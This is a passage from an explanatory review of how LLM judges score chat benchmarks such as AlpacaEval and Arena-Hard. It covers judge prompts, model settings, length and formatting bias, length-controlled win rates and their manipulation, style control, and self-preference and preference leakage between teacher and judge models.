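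A paper that compares only two recipes can avoid the problem by having the judge compare their answers directly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend this whenever a new method has an obvious competitor. Direct comparison requires one set of judgments instead of two and doesn't assume transitivity, but the result can't be placed on a public leaderboard or compared with scores from other papers.

### The judging prompt and the questions

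In Feuer and colleagues' tests, the baseline and the judging instructions affected Arena-Hard's results most. Telling the judge to write its own answer first made very little difference, although it makes each judgment longer and more expensive.

Judge prompts can differ greatly and still seem reasonable. Feuer and colleagues wrote one for other experiments in which the judge, unlike in Arena-Hard, must give separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge must also not favour longer answers and must declare a tie when in doubt.

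Changing the judge's instructions can fix one problem and worsen another. Xu and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more circular preferences. Allowing ties made both problems worse. The effect of a prompt also depends on the judge. Verga and colleagues had GPT-4 check factual answers against a reference, and its kappa with human graders ranged from 0.52 to 0.73 depending on the prompt. The best prompt told it not to "overthink", but the same advice made GPT-3.5 much worse.

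Because the settings interact, Salinas and colleagues searched through them together. They note that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard differ in several settings at once, so comparing the two benchmarks cannot show which setting matters. Their search covered 4,480 combinations of seven open models, 80 prompts, four temperatures (which control how randomly the judge picks its words) and whether the judge saw the answers in one order or both. They tested every combination on a ninth of the human-labelled comparisons, the best third on a third of them, and the best ninth on all of them. The search cost about $2,000, and they estimate that testing as many judges by AlpacaEval's or Arena-Hard's method would have cost $2 million.

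The search selects judges that agree with people on single answers, because measuring rank correlations reliably would require far more judgments. A judge chosen this way may still be biased towards one of two recipes.

Lushtaku and colleagues made the resulting design, in which the judge scores both answers from 0 to 10, the default in their JudgeArena software. With Gemini 3.1 Flash as the judge, this prompt gave a kappa of 0.17 with human voters, compared with 0.16 for Arena-Hard's prompt. Its clearer advantage was price, at $0.47 per thousand judgments compared with $1.14. The similar kappas are consistent with Feuer and colleagues' result, since judgments from two prompts can match human votes equally often and still favour different models.

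Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's carefully selected prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the order of the models barely changed. They conclude that the judge's scores depend little on the subject. But the order might have stayed much the same even with a judge that understands each subject well, because the IFEval result suggests that a varied set of models can rank similarly on very different tests.

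Li and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, since random Arena prompts produced a ranking much less like Arena's than the selected prompts did. The two findings may be compatible, because questions to historians are usually specific and demanding, whereas random Arena prompts include greetings and other requests that almost any model can handle.

### Settings of the tested model

A chat benchmark scores a model's answers, which depend on how the researcher runs the model as well as on the recipe that produced it. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B different system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Its Arena-Hard score was 44.5 normally, 53.5 when they asked for more detail and 37.5 when they asked for no markdown formatting. Asking for detail raised the score by nine points without any training, which is more than any of SimPO's Arena-Hard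 gains over DPO.

Feuer and colleagues measured the effect of two other settings on LiveBench, which checks responses against fixed answers instead of using a judge. Changing the temperature and the method of choosing words moved one Llama-3-8B model's score between 16.6 and 19.5. The chat template, the set of markers that shows a model where each turn begins, had a much larger effect. One fine-tuned Mistral-7B model scored 14.1 with one template and 3.8 with another. A judge would receive the same damaged answers, so a team that runs a rival's model with the wrong template could beat it without having a better recipe.

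Length limits can also affect the ranking. In Lushtaku and colleagues' tests, the software cut some prompts short because the EuroLLM models can process only 4,096 tokens. If the limit is too low, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering may reach it before starting the answer. Researchers must also decide whether the judge should see the reasoning or only the answer.

### Settings that papers leave out

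According to Lushtaku and colleagues, benchmark software rarely records enough of these details for others to repeat a run. Even the benchmark's name and version may not identify the judge. GPT-4.1 is the default judge in Arena-Hard v2.0's configuration file, but the official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5. JudgeArena saves the judging prompt, answer order, length limits and software versions with every result, and its makers ask users to publish this record.

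They also acknowledge that if every setting is adjustable, researchers could tune the judge until their own method comes out ahead. Fixing a default in advance makes this harder. Publishing the settings lets readers see which ones produced the reported score, but not how many others the researchers tried first.

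## Length and formatting as causes of higher scores

Even under settings that everyone accepts, recipe A may beat recipe B because its model writes longer answers or uses more headings and lists. Preference training often lengthens answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) measured the Tülu 2 models on AlpacaEval's prompts and found that DPO raised the average answer length from 204 words to 283 for the 7B version and from 184 to 267 for the 70B version.

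### Three claims about long answers

Researchers who say that judges have a length bias may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

- **Longer answers win more often.** Counting wins among existing answers is enough to show this.
- **Answers win because they are longer.** This takes an experiment that changes an answer's length and leaves its content alone. Otherwise the winners may be longer only because better models have more to say.
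- **The judge favours length more than people do.** This takes human verdicts on the same pairs of answers. A judge that rewards length exactly as much as people do would still rank recipes as people would.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, defines length bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where people prefer the longer answer minus its accuracy on pairs where they prefer the shorter one. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time when they prefer the longer answer and 60% of the time when they prefer the shorter one, its length bias is 20 points.

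Longer answers win more often with people too, so always picking the longer one matched the choices of AlpacaEval's crowd workers 62.2% of the time. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's makers did not correct for length at first because the data they had analysed showed similar biases in people.

### Padding an answer and asking for more detail

Zheng and colleagues ran a test that changed little besides length. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did in two (8.7%). All three judges called identical answers a tie, so the padding must have caused these preferences.

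The test covers only one crude kind of padding. Hu and colleagues tried a cruder one, pasting GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times, and the GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred the single copy more often than not. Strong judges evidently don't reward repetition in itself.

LLM-judged chat benchmarks reward detail. Dubois and colleagues ran six models on AlpacaEval 2 three times, once normally, once with a request to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and once with a request for as much detail as possible. The table shows each win rate before and after AlpacaEval's length correction.

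| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
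| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

One sentence in the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 GPT-4 are normally level, but asking only one of them for detail puts that model more than seven points ahead. A builder can therefore raise the score easily, though these results don't show that length alone raises it, because a detailed answer also contains more information.

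Hu and colleagues argue that longer answers score higher mainly because they contain more information. They measure the information in an answer by its conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text a reader could not have predicted from the prompt. By this measure, a detailed answer has more information than a concise one, but repeating text adds none. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical, its win rate rose from 50.0% to 70.2%.

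Newer judges differ widely. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, then counted how often five judges preferred each version. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, instead calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict on MT-Bench's human-labelled pairs. All five of Soumik's judges are among their 21:

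| Judge | Share preferring the padded answer minus share preferring the original | Correlation of length and verdict on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Norman and colleagues found no correlation above 0.011 and concluded that verbosity bias has become small, at least with the single judging prompt they used. The left column casts doubt on this conclusion, because Llama 3.3 70B has one of the lowest correlations but the strongest preference for padding. A correlation over answers from different models doesn't separate length from quality, so it can hide a preference for length if the longer answers are often weaker.

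With only 50 pairs, the small negative values for GPT-4o and Claude could be due to chance, but those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not. Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases, so even the judges that penalize padding favor completeness.

### Judges and people compared

The evidence that judges favour length more than people do is much weaker. In Hu and colleagues' study, people preferred GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers to its normal ones 10.8% of the time, and its detailed answers to its normal ones 61.6% of the time. For the GPT-4 Turbo judge, the figures were 16.0% and 65.8%. The detailed answers' rate was therefore about 51 points higher than the concise answers' rate with people, and about 50 points higher with the judge.

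*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that LLM judges gave longer answers less credit than people did, contrary to the usual assumption. It modelled the gap between judges' and people's verdicts as a function of features of the answers, using comparisons from Chatbot Arena and ratings from another benchmark. The result held for every judge on both, although the gaps for technical questions were not statistically significant.

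Dubois and colleagues correct for length even if people like long answers as much as judges do, because AlpacaEval is used as a leaderboard and builders can exploit a judge's bias in ways they probably couldn't exploit people's. A recipe could then climb the leaderboard by producing answers longer than users want.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues start with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference on each prompt from a sum of three terms:

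P(judge prefers m) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

Here logistic(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The three terms are:

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- The length term depends on d, the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's answer, and on s, the standard deviation of d over the prompts. The coefficient φ is the strength of the link between length and winning for this model.
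- The instruction term allows for prompts that are harder or easier for the baseline. Each prompt x has a difficulty γ_x, and ψ_m − ψ_b sets how much that difficulty matters for this model.

Tanh rises almost in proportion to small differences in length but levels off at 1, which fits the expectation that the thousandth extra word matters less than the tenth. It is 0.76 when an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer.

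To obtain the controlled win rate, AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero and averages the remaining probabilities:

controlled win rate = 100 × average over all prompts of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

For example, a model might have a model term of −0.3 and a length coefficient of 0.6, on a prompt whose instruction term is zero. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46. The terms add up to 0.16, which gives a raw win rate of 53.9%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.3 and the length-controlled win rate is 42.6%. The model appears to beat the baseline, but according to the regression it would lose at equal length.

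Suppose this model comes from recipe A, and recipe B's model has a model term of −0.2 and writes answers as long as the baseline's. B's win rate is 45.0% with or without the correction. A leads B by 8.9 points before the correction and trails by 2.4 points after it.

The corrected score keeps the symmetry of the raw win rate. AlpacaEval estimates the difficulties γ_x once from all models on the leaderboard, then fits the other terms for each model separately, so a new entry does not change existing scores.

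The regression estimates φ without an experiment that varies length, using only whether the model wins more often on prompts where its answer is unusually long compared with the baseline's. This makes the adjusted score possible to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but because nearly all the losses were on very short answers, the regression attributed them to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

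To limit this manipulation, AlpacaEval adds a small penalty for large values of the length coefficient φ when it fits the regression. The regression then attributes poor results to the model first, and only what remains to length. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, with almost no effect on models that don't manipulate length. The manipulation still more than triples the score, and giving the same short answer to every prompt can also benefit from the correction.

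Dubois and colleagues compared two simpler corrections. The first averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. Truncation raised that score by 40.8 points, because a handful of good answers can make up half of the average. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Truncation raised this score by 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the published method, but the correction was slightly worse on the other measures and its result no longer has the properties of a win rate.

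### What the correction changed

The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the three prompts from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%. Dubois and colleagues report that the spread between prompts across the models fell from 25% to 10% of the average score.

Part of that fall comes from higher averages. The gap between the concise and detailed versions shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1 points for Claude 2.1 and from 13.8 to 12.2 for the June 2023 GPT-4, and it grew from 5.4 to 6.2 for GPT-3.5. A twelve-point gap is about twice SimPO's largest length-controlled gain over DPO. The concise answers may really have been worse, but a team could still gain several length-controlled points by choosing a better system prompt.

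The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters to the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Dubois and colleagues found that open models with preference training fell the most in rank. A Mistral model that the company Snorkel had trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, led Claude 3 Opus by 34.9% to 29.0% before the correction and trailed it by 30.0% to 40.4% afterwards.

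Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. That could happen without anyone intending it. If annotators or judges tend to prefer the longer answer in the training pairs, DPO will train the model to write longer answers.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard

In August 2024, Chatbot Arena applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method, called style control, which adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: answer length and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. (Markdown is the simple markup that chat sites display as formatted text.) For each feature, the model uses a relative difference:

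(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Style control divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A 20-token gap therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's tanh would give both gaps the same value. Style control also fits one set of style coefficients for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each.

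Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists tend to be long. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Li and colleagues added the same four features to Arena-Hard, using densities for the markdown elements, and tested the result on Llama-3.1-70B's answers under different system prompts:

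| Instruction to Llama-3.1-70B | Average tokens | Score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| No markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Style control removes the nine points gained by asking for detail. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash show the same pattern. With style control, each of the three models scores highest without any instruction. Li and colleagues conclude that builders cannot game the controlled score through length or markdown.

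That holds for the instructions tested, but the correction can also subtract too much. Asking Llama to use as much markdown as possible raised its score by 0.4 points without style control and lowered it by 6.8 points with style control. The correction uses the same coefficients for every model, so it subtracts the average benefit of markdown even from a model that gained almost nothing from it. A recipe whose model uses many headings could therefore rank below a rival that uses fewer, even if the headings never raised its score.

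In other cases, style control corrects too little. Banning markdown reduced Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 78.6 to 61.7 without style control and from 75.5 to 62.5 with it. The ban may have harmed the content or affected formatting that the four features do not cover, such as code blocks.

### Formatting with the content held constant

The evidence that judges and people differ is better for formatting. Soumik gave the five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. The share of verdicts for markdown exceeded the share for prose by 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. These figures average over both orders of the answers, so position bias cannot explain them.

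On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to establish what people in general prefer, but the gap between 57% and 97% is wide. The gap is also consistent with *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, which found that every judge gave bold text more credit on Arena comparisons than the voters did.

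*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that GPT-4 strongly favoured every formatting pattern tested, including bold text and lists, and that preference data labelled by GPT-4 contained similar biases. DPO on such data can train a model to use the formatting GPT-4 favours, and a GPT-4 judge will then give its answers higher scores. The bias is also hard to remove. After developers retrained one reward model to reduce several biases, it still favoured bold text, and it favoured lists more than before.

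AlpacaEval's length correction has no term for formatting, so a recipe that adds bold headings without adding many words keeps its advantage. In Soumik's tests, asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them. This removes the bias, but it also removes any real benefit of a well-placed table.

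### When a correction removes real quality

Correcting for length makes sense if length is a superficial feature that happens to raise the judge's scores. But a better recipe may make answers longer by making them more complete, and the correction then removes part of a real difference in quality from the scores.

Suppose recipe B's model beats the baseline on 40% of prompts, with answers the same length as the baseline's. Recipe A's model is identical, except that on half of the prompts it adds a useful explanation, which makes its answers longer and raises its win rate on those prompts to 60%. A's raw win rate is therefore 50%. Because A wins more often where its answers are longer, the length term in the regression absorbs the difference, and A's predicted win rate at equal length is 40%. The two recipes now tie, although A is better. The penalty on φ would restore only part of the difference.

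The truncation trick works for the same reason. In both cases, length and quality vary together from prompt to prompt, so the regression cannot separate their effects on the judge. LMSYS acknowledges this problem for style control, citing a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. It proposes randomised trials as a remedy.

Hu and colleagues compared the correction's results with human preferences. They also built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that stores five baseline answers to each prompt, ranging from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words. It compares the tested model's answer with the baseline in the same length range. The last column of the table shows human preferences with these matched baselines.

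| GPT-4 Turbo's instruction | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The raw win rate is within about five points of people's preferences in every row, while the length-controlled rate is off by 24.4, 7.5 and 17.3 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable because length affects what people prefer.

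This comparison is unfair to the controlled rate, which estimates preferences at equal length. The last column is a better reference. The controlled rate differs from it by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points and the raw rate by 13.6, 9.8 and 11.3, so the controlled rate is the better estimate of preferences at equal length. Its largest error is in the last row, where it shows no preference for the improved answers, although people still preferred them at similar length.

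Matching lengths also helps estimate how much of a recipe's gain depends on length. DPO raised the Tülu 2 models' win rates at 7B, 13B and 70B by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points with length-matched baselines. Because the models start from higher scores with matched baselines, the odds of winning are a better comparison than points. DPO multiplied those odds by 2.3 to 2.7 on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 1.6 to 1.8 with matched baselines. DPO improved these models, but ordinary AlpacaEval overstates the improvement.

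*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) questions whether any after-the-fact correction for length can work. Its experiment used a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model trained to obey word limits. Changing only the limits moved the model's standard length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Some of this variation probably reflects real differences in quality, since the tightest limits leave little room for content. Still, the range is wider than three of SimPO's four length-controlled gains over DPO.

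The correction can also decide which of two recipes leads. In the same paper, adding examples with word limits to the DPO data for the Llama-3-8B base model shortened answers from 188 words to 158. The raw win rate fell from 7.8% to 7.2%, but the controlled rate rose from 13.9% to 15.7%. Both differences are small enough to be noise, but the winner would depend on which rate a paper reported.

Dubois and colleagues say their method makes the simplifying assumption that answers should be compared at equal length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts have no single right length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences on a phone or several pages on a laptop. The paper therefore adds a word limit to each AlpacaEval prompt, and any answer that exceeds it automatically loses.

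The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49.3% of the prompts and won 29.2% of its comparisons. Llama-3-70B-Instruct broke it on 10.2% and won 38.5%, although it scores only 34.4% on the ordinary length-controlled leaderboard, compared with 55.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. Stating the length removes the need to guess how long an answer the user wanted, but the score then depends heavily on whether a model can keep to a word count.

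## When one model family writes the training data and judges the result

Besides easily counted features such as length and formatting, a recipe can teach a model subtler habits that happen to suit a particular judge. The most likely source of these habits is training data from the judge's own model family.

### The loop in open recipes

Zephyr is a typical case. It was trained on GPT-3.5's dialogues and GPT-4's ratings, and GPT-4 then judged its answers. The ratings came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with answers from several models. AlpacaEval's baseline is also an OpenAI model, so one company's models can provide the training data, the baseline answers and the judgments.

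The same model family often writes the training data and judges the result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Leakage* that AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all use a GPT-4 judge and all rank models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, that were trained on the output of GPT models.

Using one model family to both produce training data and judge the results distorts a comparison between two recipes only if it affects their scores differently. The SimPO and DPO models were trained on the same preference data, so any scoring advantage from that data goes to both, although one method may gain more from it. Comparing Zephyr with and without its DPO step is riskier, because only the DPO version was trained on GPT-4's ratings. The risk is greatest when one recipe uses GPT-4's answers and the other uses text written by people.

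### Self-preference, preference leakage and good taste

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond their quality. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and baseline, self-preference would lower every tested model's score but would not necessarily favour one recipe over another. Preference leakage is the inflation of a student model's score when the judge or a related model wrote the output the student was trained on. It can occur even if the judge never sees its own text. A high score for a student of GPT-4 may also involve no bias, since training on GPT-4's output may have improved the student's answers and GPT-4 may be scoring them accurately.

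Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. If the student's answers are better, an equally capable judge from an unrelated family will prefer them about as often, and so will people. If the unrelated judge and people both prefer them less often, the related judge is biased. This bias is called self-preference if the judge wrote the answers and preference leakage if its student did. Without human verdicts, changing the judge can show that the judges disagree, but not which one is wrong.

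### Judges and their own answers

In an early study, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that people and three LLM judges gave to six models. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the judges favoured their own answers. A controlled test would have required rewriting one model's answer in another's style, which is hard to do without changing its quality.

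Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own news summaries from those written by two other models and by people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples, and self-preference rose with self-recognition. This relationship is a correlation, and it also held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts.

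A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using tests with answer keys. When only one of two maths answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

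Even that 86% may not be favouritism, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may accept a wrong answer from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) replaced the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured the difference. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

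On AlpacaEval's prompts, the remainder was about zero with the smallest Qwen2.5 model as judge, 11.9 points with the 32B version and 22.9 points with Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4 chose its own weaker news summaries less often than other models' weaker ones. Language models decided which answers were weaker in both tasks, so these results are less reliable than those from tests with answer keys.

Recent studies still disagree on whether LLM judges favour their own model's answers. All eight judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, did so, including judges whose own answers ranked among the weakest. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference was no longer significant after adjustment for quality and each judge's severity. Labelling a text as the judge's own or as another's did change its score in that study, but chat benchmarks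 don't include such labels.

Li and colleagues, who built Arena-Hard, checked whether its rankings favored models from the judge's own family. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, five OpenAI models ranked on average 0.6 places higher than in Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard prompts, and four Claude models ranked one place lower. (The paper reports 0.8 for Claude, apparently because it divides by five.) With Gemini 1.5 Pro added as a second judge, the OpenAI models ranked 0.4 places lower than in Chatbot Arena and the Claude models half a place higher. Shifts this small among twenty models are weak evidence of bias. They also concern the companies' own models, whereas the open recipes train other models on those companies' output.

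### The preference-leakage experiment

Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, drawn at random from UltraFeedback. They then fine-tuned two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers, which gave three students per base model. They avoided chat versions of the base models because those might already have learned from other models' output. The students then answered the prompts of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and the three models that had written the training data judged the students' answers in pairs.

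Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of generator i, against the student of generator j. The student's average under the two judges is

AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

and the preference leakage score is

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

Each fraction measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both judges, relative to that average.

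Suppose student A wins 60% of its comparisons with student B when A's teacher judges and 45% when B's teacher judges. B then wins 40% under A's teacher and 55% under its own. A's average win rate is 52.5%, and its 60% under its own teacher is 14.3% higher than that. B's average is 47.5%, and its 55% under its own teacher is 15.8% higher. The score is the mean of these two increases, about 15%. When two students are nearly equal, the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates for either student, which is also 15 percentage points here.

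In one comparison on AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a 55.1% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. The score is 18.4%. Each judge scored its own student higher, so a researcher comparing these two training sets would get the opposite result by changing the judge.

| Base model | Generators and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
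| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

In a bootstrap over Arena-Hard's prompts, the scores were significant for every pair that includes Gemini but not for the other two pairs. The exact sizes of the scores are less certain, since rewording the judging prompt raised the first Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%.

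### Why GPT-4o and Llama show no leakage

The score ignores differences in quality that both judges agree on. If GPT-4o's data had simply produced a better student, both judges would prefer that student by the same margin and the score would be zero. For the same reason, the score misses any bias that the two judges share. GPT-4o and Llama may favour the same style. Each would then prefer both students to a model trained on human-written text, and the score would still be zero.

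It is also possible that Gemini causes most of the leakage. If each judge adds a fixed bonus to its own student's win rate, the score for a pair is roughly the sum of the two bonuses. The averages for Mistral then imply a bonus of about 20 points from Gemini, 4 from GPT-4o and −4 from Llama. The averages for Qwen imply 24, 4 and −2, in the same order.

The judges fall in the same order when their bias is measured against human verdicts. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' majority vote, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least. *Play Favorites* (2025), which adjusts for answer quality, also found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families and Llama judges did not.

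However, fixed bonuses do not explain all the results. When Li, Sun and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average scores for Mistral were 10.4% for Claude with GPT-4o, 11.8% with Gemini and −3.5% with Llama. To fit these scores, Claude's bonus would have to be about 7 points with GPT-4o and −8 with Gemini. How much a judge favours its student evidently also depends on the rival student.

### What makes the leakage larger or smaller

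Further tests with Mistral-7B varied how the generator and judge were related and how the student learned. The generators were GPT-4o and Gemini unless the table lists others.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| The generator is also the judge | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge writes the data, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge writes the data, using new prompts | 22.3% |
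| The judge is a close relative (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| The judge is an older relative (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |
| The generator only ranks answers, and the student learns by DPO | 5.2% |
| The student sees four examples in its prompt and is not trained on them | −2.7% |

Open recipes rarely use the same model version to write the data and judge the result, so the rows for related models are closer to practice than the first row. The second and third rows suggest that leakage can occur even when a team doesn't use the judge's output, if its data come from a model that learned from the judge.

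Preference optimisation seems to leak much less than imitation, but the test changed both the training method and who wrote the training text. The researchers first fine-tuned the student on human-written data. The student then wrote two answers to each prompt, and the generator only chose between them. Because the generator wrote none of the training text, the lower score of 5.2% may have little to do with DPO itself. That score is also a poor estimate for a recipe like Zephyr's, because Zephyr first imitated GPT-3.5's dialogues and then trained on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated answers written by models other than Zephyr.

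Smaller students tended to show more leakage. In the Llama 3 family, the leakage score fell from 26.8% at 1B to 23.4% at 8B. In Qwen2.5, it was 31.1% at 0.5B, peaked at 35.4% at 3B and was 27.9% at 14B. Li, Sun and colleagues suspect that small models mainly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as format. This uneven trend matters for open post-training because small models are common there.

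Diluting the data reduced the leakage without removing it. The researchers kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of one generator's answers and filled the rest of the 30,000 examples with human-written data or with answers from many models. The score rose with the generator's share, and they found no threshold below which leakage clearly disappeared.

The judges do not seem to recognise answers from student models trained on their output, since they did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them. But a small text classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified with 82.4% accuracy which one had written an answer, so the teachers' output evidently leaves traces in the students' text. Having another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style reduced the preference leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising their format reduced it to 9.8%.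 For Llama and Gemini, the same changes reduced the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Part of preference leakage is therefore a bias towards style and formatting that differs from judge to judge, and a correction for headings and lists would probably remove only some of it.

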